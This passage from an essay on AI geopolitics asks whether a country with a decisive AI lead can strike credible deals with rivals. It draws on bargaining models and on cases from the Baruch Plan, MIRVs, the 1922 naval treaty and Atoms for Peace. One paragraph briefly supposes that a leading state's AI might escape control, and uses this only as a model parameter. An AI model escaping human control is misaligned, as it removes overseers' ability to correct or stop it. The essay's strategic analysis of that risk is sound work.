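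The weakening side can instead wait. The rising side can try to persuade it to wait by giving it everything this year, which is worth 1. But from next year the rising side will be strong enough to take 0.9 a year, so the weakening side can expect only 0.1 a year, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting is worth 1.9 in total, which is less than acting is worth, so the weakening side acts.

Both sides would be better off with a deal. If acting also reduces the rising side's payoff by 1, each side ends up with 4 and the remaining 2 is lost. A believable promise of 0.4 every year would be worth 4 to the weakening side, removing its reason to act, and the rising side would keep 6. But next year the rising side will be able to take 0.9, while keeping the promise would leave it only 0.6. Both sides can see this in advance, so the weakening side has no reason to believe the promise.

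Powell's general rule is that the rising side can credibly offer at most this year's stake plus the discounted value of whatever it could not take for itself later. Here that is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 9), or 1.9 again. The other side acts preventively if it can get more than this by doing so.

Fearon argues that a weakening state goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. It does not have to think that its rival is wicked, or even that its rival will attack. His example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to a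 state that is close to building superintelligence, and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before the state succeeds.

The result depends on how much the weakening side would lose by acting. If it lost 4 instead of 1, preventive action would be worth only 1, and it would wait and take its 1.9. This matches the supporters' prediction that a rival with no good way to fight back accepts poor terms because the alternative is worse. A nuclear war would certainly cause large enough losses to produce this result. Covert sabotage might not, so the outcome depends largely on whether China could disable an American project without starting a larger war.

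The size of the shift also matters, and a decisive lead would be an extreme case. If the weakening side could still expect about a third of the stake each year after the shift, waiting would be worth 4 and that side would have no reason to act. Powell emphasizes large and rapid shifts, but the dissertation *Commitment and conflict* finds that fairly slow ones can also lead to preventive war.

### What could make the promise believable

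For a promise to be believable, the weaker side must be able to keep something even if the stronger side breaks the promise. In the example, the weaker side would need to be able to hold about a third of the stake rather than a tenth. The stronger side can make this possible by limiting its own future power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states sometimes do this by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning weapons programs. Fearon mentions an older custom in which European states that gained territory let their rivals make gains too.

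The United States could leave China's nuclear deterrent intact. China already controls these weapons, so it would rely less on American goodwill than it would with a written guarantee. The United States would still have to refrain from deploying the sensors and missile defenses that might defeat them, and with superintelligence it might be able to build those quickly if it changed its mind. A deterrent is also better at protecting a government's survival than at protecting its share of the benefits. If American companies stopped sending China new medicines, for example, China could not credibly threaten nuclear war in response.

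Shared control of compute could protect China's other interests as well as its survival. If a third of the world's AI chips were in China and the United States couldn't switch them off, China would still have them if Washington broke its promises. Alternatively, the largest training runs could require both governments' approval. Either arrangement would be less useful to China if American methods were so much better that China's third of the chips produced only a tenth of the results. Washington would also give up some of the lead that was meant to get China to negotiate.

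In a staged transfer, the United States might share some technology, China might close a project, and each would take the next step only if the other had kept its word. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager model a similar bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They find that this can work where paying the laggard would fail. The shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a continuing reason to comply.

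Stafford and Trager also find that when the rewards for coming first are high, such a deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is too small, the laggard would rather race. If it is too large, the leader no longer worries about the laggard and has little reason to keep sharing. This is a serious problem for a plan to build a decisive lead before making an offer, because China would be readier to sign by then but the United States would have less reason to keep its side of the deal.

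Carrying out an agreement in stages still leaves the question of who goes first. Washington and Moscow were divided over the same question in the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The last stage is always difficult because once the leader no longer needs anything from the other side, the other side's threat to stop cooperating has no force.

Verification would help China find out if the United States was breaking a promise, but this would be useful only if China could still respond. Inspectors who discovered a secret American project a week before it succeeded would be of little help. Verification therefore works best alongside something else on this list, such as China having its own compute.

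### Why inspections can frighten the side that is inspected

Inspections can give a rival information to use in a war, a drawback that Gan's model leaves out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but the inspectors would also learn where its bases are and how strong its defenses look. If inspections revealed only cheating, rivals in their model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

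Inspections under a deal must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by exploiting what it had learned. If one country needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both want one.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors for years after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 and had no banned weapons to hide, but Saddam's government believed the United States would use the most intrusive inspections to help overthrow it. Because he obstructed them, the inspections never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of armies, and Britain refused them for fear of revealing its own weaknesses. The most successful limits of the period were on large warships, which each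 country could count using its own spies.

Inspections have to be more intrusive if the banned activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian work. They are also more dangerous for a secretive state, because inspectors might learn about unrelated matters such as corruption or disloyal officers. Coe and Vaynman contrast producing nuclear material, which needs a few large plants, with turning it into bombs, which a country could do at any of its military bases.

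AI has some of both problems. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity at a large data center without learning much else. But they might need to examine the code to tell a new product from an attempt to build superintelligence.

A large American lead would probably make the trade-off worse for both countries. China would be in more danger if it gave a list of its data centers to a country that could disable them all. A Chinese inspector who understood what was in an American data center could take home the methods that gave the United States its lead.

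The terms of the deal also affect how much inspection it needs. Coe and Vaynman, like Aschenbrenner, think a cap on nuclear weapons is easier to keep than a complete ban, and they add that it needs less monitoring. Similarly, a deal that left China with some advanced AI of its own might require less intrusive inspections than a ban on Chinese superintelligence.

### What the models leave out

The race models set the gap between rivals and their enmity independently, but one policy can change both. Cutting off chips may widen the gap and also persuade the rival that losing would be a disaster. How much a lead helps depends on which effect is larger, and these models can't be used to compare them.

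The bargaining example leaves out loss of control, and including it changes the answer. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rising side's AI escapes control next year and leaves nothing for anyone, and that preventive action would stop this. Even a fully believable promise of 0.4 a year would then be worth only about 3.3 to the weakening side, so it would still take preventive action. To avoid that, the rising side would have to promise almost half or make its AI safer. China might therefore reasonably ask for a say in how carefully the United States builds superintelligence, as well as a share of what it produces.

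These models also treat each country as one person with one set of aims. They leave out companies that lobby against a deal, allies, and officials who refuse to believe bad news. Fearon says that irrationality and domestic politics matter, and that he set them aside to see whether war could happen without them. Elections matter especially for the promise, because a president can offer China 0.4 a year forever but will be in office for at most eight years.

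## Two American nuclear leads that brought no Soviet restraint

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control and offered to eventually give up its bombs if the Soviet Union agreed not to build any. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union built a bomb. In the 1970s, the United States also had a lead of about five years in missiles that carry several warheads. The two governments discussed a ban, but both ended up with thousands of the warheads.

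Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the first case for lessons about AI. They point out large differences between the two technologies. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies develop most AI. More nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate, and AI has no obvious similar plateau. They warn that this is only one episode, so officials' reasoning at the time is better evidence than the outcome.

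### The American offer of 1946

Some American officials at first hoped that the bomb would bring political change in Moscow. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, advised President Roosevelt not to share atomic information without a real concession, such as a more liberal Soviet government. By July 1945 he wanted liberalization as a precondition for any cooperation on the bomb. By September he had dropped this condition, because he saw that the Soviets were very unlikely to accept it and he had become more worried about the bomb itself. He now proposed a covenant in which the Soviet Union would not develop atomic weapons, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb.

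Stimson's covenant is close to what Aschenbrenner would offer China, and Stimson's earlier demand is close to Amodei's hope of spreading democracy. Zaidi and Dafoe think Stimson completely misread what the Soviet leadership wanted when he made the demand, and that the covenant was poorly thought out because it had no safeguards or punishments.

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, also changed his mind. He had taken a harder line on the bomb and the Soviet Union, but he accepted a cooperative plan late in 1945, a few months after Hiroshima, after he realized that the American monopoly on the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

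The most detailed American plan came out in March 1946. It was named after Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, but consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work. The consultants thought inspections alone could not work, because power stations and bombs use the same uranium and many of the same plants. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear operations. Inspectors would no longer have to guess why a country was mining uranium, because any national mine would break the rules.

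The consultants also planned for the arrangement's possible collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no government would be helpless if the others withdrew. This was a serious attempt to solve the commitment problem, since plants on Soviet soil would have given Moscow something to fall back on if Washington broke its word.

The plan had a technical weakness and a political one. It relied on "denaturing", or treating nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it, which does not work. It also left the American bombs until the end. Each country would disclose and hand over its facilities in stages, but the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs and did not specify what would happen to those it already had.

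### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and rewrote parts of the plan. On June 14, 1946, he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a proposal that reversed the order of the plan's steps.

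| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | An international authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The authority controls only dangerous activities; private companies can mine and refine | No international ownership |
| Early steps | Countries disclose their facilities in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
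| American bombs | Given up at the end, with no date | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Violators | Penalties left open | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | Each country punishes violations under its own laws; the veto stays |

The early survey mattered most to the military balance. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its atomic facilities before the United States gave up anything comparable. Washington could then abandon the plan and keep what it had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same complaint to Truman in July 1946. He thought the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Under the plan, they would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

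The United States wanted to keep its bombs until last because its army was going home while the Soviet army was still in Eastern Europe. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives this as the reason Washington refused to surrender its deterrent without adequate controls. A government that destroyed its bombs in the first three months could not have replaced them quickly if the controls never arrived.

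The sequence Gromyko proposed was at least as one-sided. The Americans would have given up their atomic bombs almost at once, while the Soviet Union would have kept its large army. Soviet courts would have been responsible for punishing any Soviet scientist who kept working on a bomb under Stalin's orders. Historians think Moscow never expected the Americans to accept.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto. The Soviet Union could block any decision of the UN Security Council, and he insisted that no country should be able to block the punishment of a violator. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Wallace all thought this was the wrong thing to fight over, because if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the other countries could respond however they liked, including by going to war, despite a Soviet veto. But Baruch had told the American public that ending the veto on punishments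 was essential, which left him very little room to compromise.

The Soviet position shifted somewhat in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On October 29 Molotov attacked the American plan at the UN as a device for keeping the monopoly, and warned that the other side might find atomic bombs too, "and perhaps something else". In early November he suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved. One of the delegation's scientific advisers had been warning that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose all verification.

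By then Baruch was pressing for a vote. The commission accepted his plan in principle on December 20, after Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946). On December 30 it adopted its full report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as the *New York Herald Tribune* reported in an article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and nothing came of it. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the result a tribute to the proposal's fairness. The vote was a diplomatic success, but the plan was useless without the Soviet Union.

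### Did either side want a deal?

Many historians doubt it. On the American side, Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his team did not try harder because they were content with no deal, which would leave the United States dominant in atomic weapons for decades. Truman was interested in early 1946 but lost interest by mid-year, as the Soviet Union became more assertive in Turkey and elsewhere. After that, the administration negotiated mainly so that Moscow would get the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that officials who think mostly in terms of national power may support international control, and their support can be crucial, but they drop it quickly when circumstances change.

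The lead itself contributed to this attitude. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need about twenty years to catch up. He thought they lacked the industry, and believed the United States and its allies could buy up the world's good uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its allies controlled 97 percent of world output. He kept this effort secret, so very few people could question the forecast that rested on it. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Groves had relied on denying the Soviets a scarce input, as supporters of chip controls hope to do to China now, and had overestimated the delay by a factor of about five.

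The evidence on Stalin is at least as discouraging. In August 1945, immediately after the United States used two atomic bombs, he launched a crash program to build one. Holloway thinks the concessions of November 1946 were meant to make the Soviet position look reasonable, and does not take them as a sign that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one.

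Stalin also had reasons to fear inspectors, who would have found the sites of his atomic program at a time when several prominent people in the West wanted to destroy it. Generals including Curtis LeMay favored a preventive attack. A member of the audience recalled the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing for one too, on the grounds that a later war between two atomic powers would be much worse. As in Coe and Vaynman's other cases, inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would probably have seemed to the other like a way to identify targets.

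It's quite possible, then, that Stalin would have rejected any terms. If so, the failure of the Baruch Plan is poor evidence that the American lead provoked him, or that Baruch's changes wrecked a deal. But the United States never tested this by offering to stop making bombs at the start, to disclose its facilities at the same time as the Soviets disclosed theirs, or to begin by building some of the Authority's plants in the Soviet Union. Such an offer would have made the Americans somewhat less secure and might have helped the Soviet program. Stalin wanted to copy the American bomb, and even the official history that the US government published in August 1945 had been useful to his scientists.

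If Stalin could not be persuaded, that also counts against the strategy of winning first. The United States had a complete nuclear monopoly and was offering to share the peaceful benefits, but this did not slow the Soviet program, which had sped up after the United States used the bomb.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the American lead was not decisive. In January 1946 the United States had about seven bombs, although one military plan written that month assumed 196. It had 13 at the end of 1947. American planners did not know where to find many Soviet targets, and they expected the Soviet army to occupy much of Europe in a war. Stalin could ignore the monopoly because he could survive it, whereas a country facing superintelligence might not survive. The case is therefore most relevant to a lead that looks overwhelming but cannot yet compel anyone, a stage that a leader in AI would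 have to pass through.

Zaidi and Dafoe also list changes in history that might have made control possible. Two of them, a Soviet leadership willing to accept junior status and successful American coercion, fit the idea of negotiating from a commanding lead. But another is rough equality in both atomic and conventional forces, because two equal sides would have found it easier to identify a symmetrical bargain.

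### "Situations of strength"

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the monopoly much sooner than Washington had expected. Acheson, by now secretary of state, concluded that the United States needed more strength before it could get anything from talks. At a news conference on February 8, 1950, he said the aim was to create "situations so strong that out of them can be grown agreement", as quoted in the New Zealand Press Association's *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression*. Truman said the next day that he and Acheson agreed completely.

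Acheson reasoned that the Soviet Union kept agreements only when they recorded facts it could not change. His example, in a summary kept by the Truman Library (1950), was Berlin. The Soviets ignored Western rights in the city until the airlift of 1948 and 1949 showed that they would gain nothing by doing so, and then they cooperated. The example is good but narrow, because the airlift got Stalin to end a blockade that had already failed, not to give up a weapon or a territory.

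In March he ruled out a military showdown as a policy for a democracy. The Ashburton Guardian's *Relations with Russia* (1950) reported that he said the United States was always ready to negotiate, but warned people not to raise their hopes, because nobody who had lived through the postwar years could be optimistic about Soviet good faith.

NSC-68, a secret report on national strategy that Truman's National Security Council circulated in April 1950, reflects the same thinking. On January 31, when he decided to go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb, Truman had also asked for a review of American objectives. The text, which the Federation of American Scientists has published as *NSC 68*, considers carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a much faster build-up of the free world's political, economic and military strength, and recommends the build-up. NSC-68 does not rule out negotiation,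 but treats it as a later step that would record a gradual Soviet retreat already brought about by Western strength.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* notes that NSC-68 at first seemed likely to be forgotten. Then North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and American military spending roughly tripled over the next few years. The negotiation that was supposed to follow this buildup mostly did not happen.

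### Why the moment to negotiate kept receding

Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of international relations and former diplomat, wrote a 1962 book about this policy called *Negotiation from Strength*. She thought the phrase was popular because it combined two opposite ideas of diplomacy, as compromise and as war by other means, so people who wanted a settlement and people who wanted a victory could both support it. In a passage quoted in Kirkus Reviews' review of the book, she wrote that by 1960 the policy had left the West in a negotiating position "much inferior" to the one it had started with in 1950.

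In an essay in *Power and International Relations* (Ball and Lee, 2014), the political scientist James Richardson sets out Coral Bell's central argument. Western leaders were so busy pursuing absolute military strength that they lost sight of their relative strength, which was at its best in the early to mid-1950s. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, and the two superpowers together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. An American official watching the stockpile grow could easily have concluded that next year would be a better time to talk. But the Soviet Union was also getting stronger, and by the end of the decade it could threaten American cities, which it could barely do at the beginning. By the early 1960s, Richardson writes, skilful Soviet diplomacy had narrowed the agenda to the future of West Berlin, where the West was most exposed.

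Bell had several explanations for the delay, and they reinforced each other:

- *The target was out of reach.* The members of NATO, the Western military alliance, never raised the forces that their own plans called for. At Lisbon in 1952 they agreed to aim for 96 divisions, and they came nowhere near it. A government that will negotiate only once it is strong enough can wait forever if its allies will not pay for the strength.
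- *The public mood that paid for the build-up also made talks dangerous.* In 1949 Americans learned of the communist victory in China and the Soviet bomb, and they also learned of communist spies in their own government. Fear made it easier to raise money for arms, and harder for any politician to be seen making concessions.
- *The people in charge distrusted negotiation.* Winston Churchill wanted to explore what the Soviets might accept. Acheson was sceptical, and his successor, John Foster Dulles, thought almost any negotiation was dangerous.

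Bell also argued that fear of loss moves governments more than hope of gain. Negotiating from strength meant using a better military position to get a better settlement, which would have been a loss for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could therefore be expected to resist harder than the West would push. A demand that China abandon superintelligence would create the same asymmetry, at least if Chinese leaders believed they were already on the way to having it.

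It was hard to tell whether the right moment to negotiate had come. In March 1952, when the Western build-up was well under way, Stalin offered to let Germany reunite as a neutral country. The Western governments insisted on free elections first and kept bringing West Germany into their defenses. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant it. A believer in situations of strength could see the offer as proof that the policy was working or as a trick to undermine it, and either reading was a reason to continue the build-up.

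Bell's critics can fairly object that she judged the policy only by its negotiations. The build-up may have prevented a war or kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe, and both would be worth a weaker position in talks about Berlin. She was also writing in the early 1960s, and many people regard the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles as the policy's great success. Her account still establishes that neither Acheson nor his successors decided in advance how much strength would be enough, so every gain was a reason to wait for the next one.

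### How missiles came to carry several warheads

Bell later admired Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford, partly because Kissinger did pay attention to relative strength and used it in negotiations. Yet one of the clearest cases of a wasted lead happened while Kissinger was in charge.

Early long-range missiles mostly carried one warhead each. In the 1960s American engineers developed multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. The rocket lifts a small platform, called the bus, into space. The bus aims and releases one warhead, then uses small engines to change course slightly before releasing the next. The warheads fall on different targets, which can be hundreds of miles apart. The Pentagon wanted MIRVs because they could overwhelm the missile defenses the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, and because they were a cheap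 way to hit more targets.

MIRVs give an advantage to whichever side shoots first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force destroys only 500 of the other side's missiles. If every missile has three warheads, 667 missiles are enough to destroy all 1,000, and the attacker still has 333 left. Both sides then have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if neither wants a war. Attacking would still be risky because submarines at sea would survive, but MIRVs made missiles in silos both more threatening and more tempting to attack.

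The United States first tested its two MIRV missiles in August 1968. The Soviet Union did not test one until 1973. In between, the two countries opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. This was the best chance to stop the technology, because generals will not rely on a missile that has not been tested several times, and each country could monitor the other's test flights with radar and listening posts. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both sides to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

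That spring each delegation proposed a MIRV ban containing a condition that the other was almost certain to reject:

- The American draft banned testing and deployment but not production. The United States had tested its MIRVs and could have gone on making and storing them, while the Soviet Union could never have found out whether its own worked. The draft also required inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused.
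- The Soviet draft banned production and deployment but not testing. Soviet engineers could have caught up by testing, while the Americans gave up the missiles they were about to put into service. No satellite could have checked what was being made inside a factory.

Neither government tried very hard to reach agreement on MIRV limits. The United States deployed its first MIRV missiles in silos in June 1970, and by August its negotiators had switched to a proposal without MIRV limits. The SALT agreements of May 1972 limited missile defenses and froze the number of missile launchers, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

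### What the MIRV lead bought

The American lead in MIRVs lasted about five years. By 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying them too, and the technology suited it better because its missiles were bigger and could carry more. It eventually had 308 of its largest type, each with up to ten warheads, for a total of roughly 3,000 warheads against about 1,050 American missiles in silos. By the end of the decade many Americans feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based force, a danger their own invention had created. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through the implications of "a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

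The American lead in MIRVs may have made Washington more willing to sign the 1972 freeze, an effect that arguments about AI usually overlook. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles to America's 1,054, and Washington could accept this partly because its missiles would carry more warheads. But the United States had accepted a lasting disadvantage in the number and size of missiles in exchange for a temporary advantage in warheads.

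Another possibility is that the Soviet Union would have refused any ban until it had caught up. Its military had just spent years and a great deal of money ending the American lead in missile numbers, and was unlikely to accept a rule that made it permanently inferior in the next technology.

As with the Baruch Plan, nobody made the offer that would have settled the question. Here that offer was a ban on testing alone, monitored from a distance and combined with a halt to American deployment, which would have required both sides to give something up. The United States had little interest in it because the armed services wanted the weapons, the Soviets seemed to be years behind, and giving up a working technology in return for a promise not to develop it looked like a bad trade. This fits Stafford and Trager's finding about leaders who are too far ahead. In both 1946 and 1970, the United States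 had something to trade because it was ahead, but being ahead also made it reluctant to trade.

The two countries later agreed to limit MIRVs. The SALT II treaty of 1979 capped the number of missiles that could carry them at a level higher than either side had reached, but the US Senate never ratified it. In January 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and while Russia was weak, the American and Russian presidents signed START II, which would have removed MIRVs from all land-based missiles. The treaty never came into force, though supporters of negotiating from strength could call its signing a late success. In June 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, which Russia regarded as part of the bargain, and the next day Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II.

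## Three agreements cited in favour of negotiating from strength

Supporters of negotiating from strength have better examples than the Baruch Plan and MIRVs. In 1922 the United States, which could outbuild any other navy, persuaded its rivals to scrap battleships. From the 1950s the United States shared civilian nuclear technology, and most countries eventually promised not to build a bomb. In 1987, four years after new American missiles arrived in Europe, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all its missiles of the same class. Each time, countries accepted a limit on capability, as they would have to in a deal on superintelligence.

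### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new battleships, the most powerful weapons of the day. The United States did not yet have the strongest navy. Japan's delegates to the Washington conference put the ratio of existing British, American and Japanese naval strength at 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). But the United States had plans for 50 modern battleships and an economy that could pay for them. Britain was short of money and faced coming third if the race continued.

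President Warren Harding meant to use this advantage. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute quotes him as planning to talk sweetly to the other powers and, if they refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" The threat was partly a bluff, because many Americans wanted to spend less on the navy and Congress might never have paid for the ships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Senator William Borah led the opposition in Congress. London and Tokyo still had to plan for the possibility that Congress would pay for the ships.

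On November 12, 1921, the secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised delegates expecting a ceremonial opening by proposing that nobody build a capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) for ten years. Britain, the United States and Japan would also scrap 66 ships, which The Spectator (1921) reported would leave them with 22, 18 and 10. The United States would scrap 30 of the 66, the most of the three, including 15 still under construction. It had already spent $330 million on those 15, though the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out that scrapping ships would also save it hundreds of millions.

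The treaty of February 1922 set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the capital ships of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy each got a third of the American total.

| | Limit on each ship | Limit on each navy's total |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns | 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 for France and Italy |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, with a few exceptions | 135,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 for France and Italy |
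| Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns | None |

Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American total, not 60. It expected to fight any war with the United States in the western Pacific, close to its own bases, and calculated that it could win there with 70 percent. The US Navy had calculated much the same, so the Americans insisted on 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half times the tonnage of the largest battleship the treaty allowed.

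Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60 percent despite his officers' protests. He thought Japan would lose an arms race and might ruin itself trying to win. In return he got a ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. Japan became harder to attack, even with a smaller navy, because an American fleet would have to cross the ocean and fight without a major base nearby.

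The Americans knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept because a secret codebreaking office called the Black Chamber, run by Herbert Yardley, was reading the cables between Tokyo and its delegates. American shipbuilding gave Japan a reason to negotiate, but the codebreaking may explain why Japan got 60 percent and not, say, 65. A country well ahead in AI might also be able to read its rival's messages, but the rival could suspect this and refuse to talk, or find out later and feel cheated. Yardley described the operation in a 1931 book, when the treaty's opponents in Tokyo were already gaining influence.

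Katō did what Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect China to do. He saw that his country would lose the race and took the best terms he could get. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, defended the ratio for the same reason. He had seen Detroit's car factories and the Texas oil fields, and he thought the treaty mainly held back the Americans.

But Hughes made his offer before the United States had built its lead, and he offered to give up most of that planned lead. If he had waited until the new American ships were in service, he would have had a stronger navy, but Japan would also have had more new battleships to give up. The equivalent in AI would be for Washington to cancel some of the largest American training runs and data centers in exchange for limits on China's. Neither Aschenbrenner's plan nor the entente strategy includes anything like that.

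### How the naval limits held and how they ended

The treaty had no inspectors and mostly didn't need them. Battleships took years to build, and only a few large shipyards could build them, so each country could count the others' ships with its own spies, as Coe and Vaynman note. Measuring the ships was harder. Italy built cruisers more than 1,000 tons over the limit and lied about the size of its later battleships.

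Navies also competed in whatever the treaty still allowed. They soon raced to build cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest the rules allowed. A limit on compute could have a similar effect in AI if companies responded by putting more effort into algorithms, which are much harder to count than chips.

Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. Their opposition to the navy's leaders grew until it ended in a violent clash over the London treaty of 1930, which extended the limits to smaller ships (Asada 1993, *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*). By 1934 the navy was demanding a drastic revision of the whole system (Fatton 2017, *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*). In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

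It is hard to know how much the unequal ratio contributed. The Great Depression hit Japan badly, and extremist officers murdered politicians they considered weak, so any treaty might have been in trouble. But a ratio that ranked Japan below two Western powers gave those officers a grievance that equal limits would not have. Goldstein and Salib expect China to object to permanent second place in AI for much the same reason.

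Aschenbrenner cites this treaty as a warning about breakout. Japan did break out, but slowly. In 1937 it began the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. Japan hid the ship's true size from the Americans but could not finish it until December 1941, and by then the United States had been building new battleships for four years. Some secrecy was tolerable under the treaty because cheating took so long, whereas a breakout in AI might take only months.

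### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both cite Atoms for Peace as a model for sharing the benefits of AI. At the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would use it in power stations, medicine and farming. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb four years earlier, and Eisenhower did not ask it to disarm first.

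Under the program that followed, the United States supplied reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody was misusing it.

The bargain became a general treaty only in 1968. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, has different rules for two groups of countries:

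- Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promised not to help anyone else get the bomb, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.
- All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it.

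The safeguards work a little like an audit. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with what they can count, weigh and sample. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show if anyone has opened a container. They aim to detect the diversion of enough material for one bomb before the country can finish building it. The IAEA puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

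This system is much better at watching declared sites than at finding secret ones. Iraq ran a weapons program while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities, and the inspectors learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked countries to sign an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, but signing is voluntary.

### Who took the nuclear bargain

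About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did. India first tested a bomb in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most experts believe it does. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. All four had dangerous enemies and doubted that anyone else would reliably protect them.

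Peaceful technology made some of these programs easier. Atoms for Peace provided the first reactors in Israel and Pakistan. India got the plutonium for its 1974 test from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Sharing AI would create the same problem, because a country could use the same chips to develop medicines or weapons.

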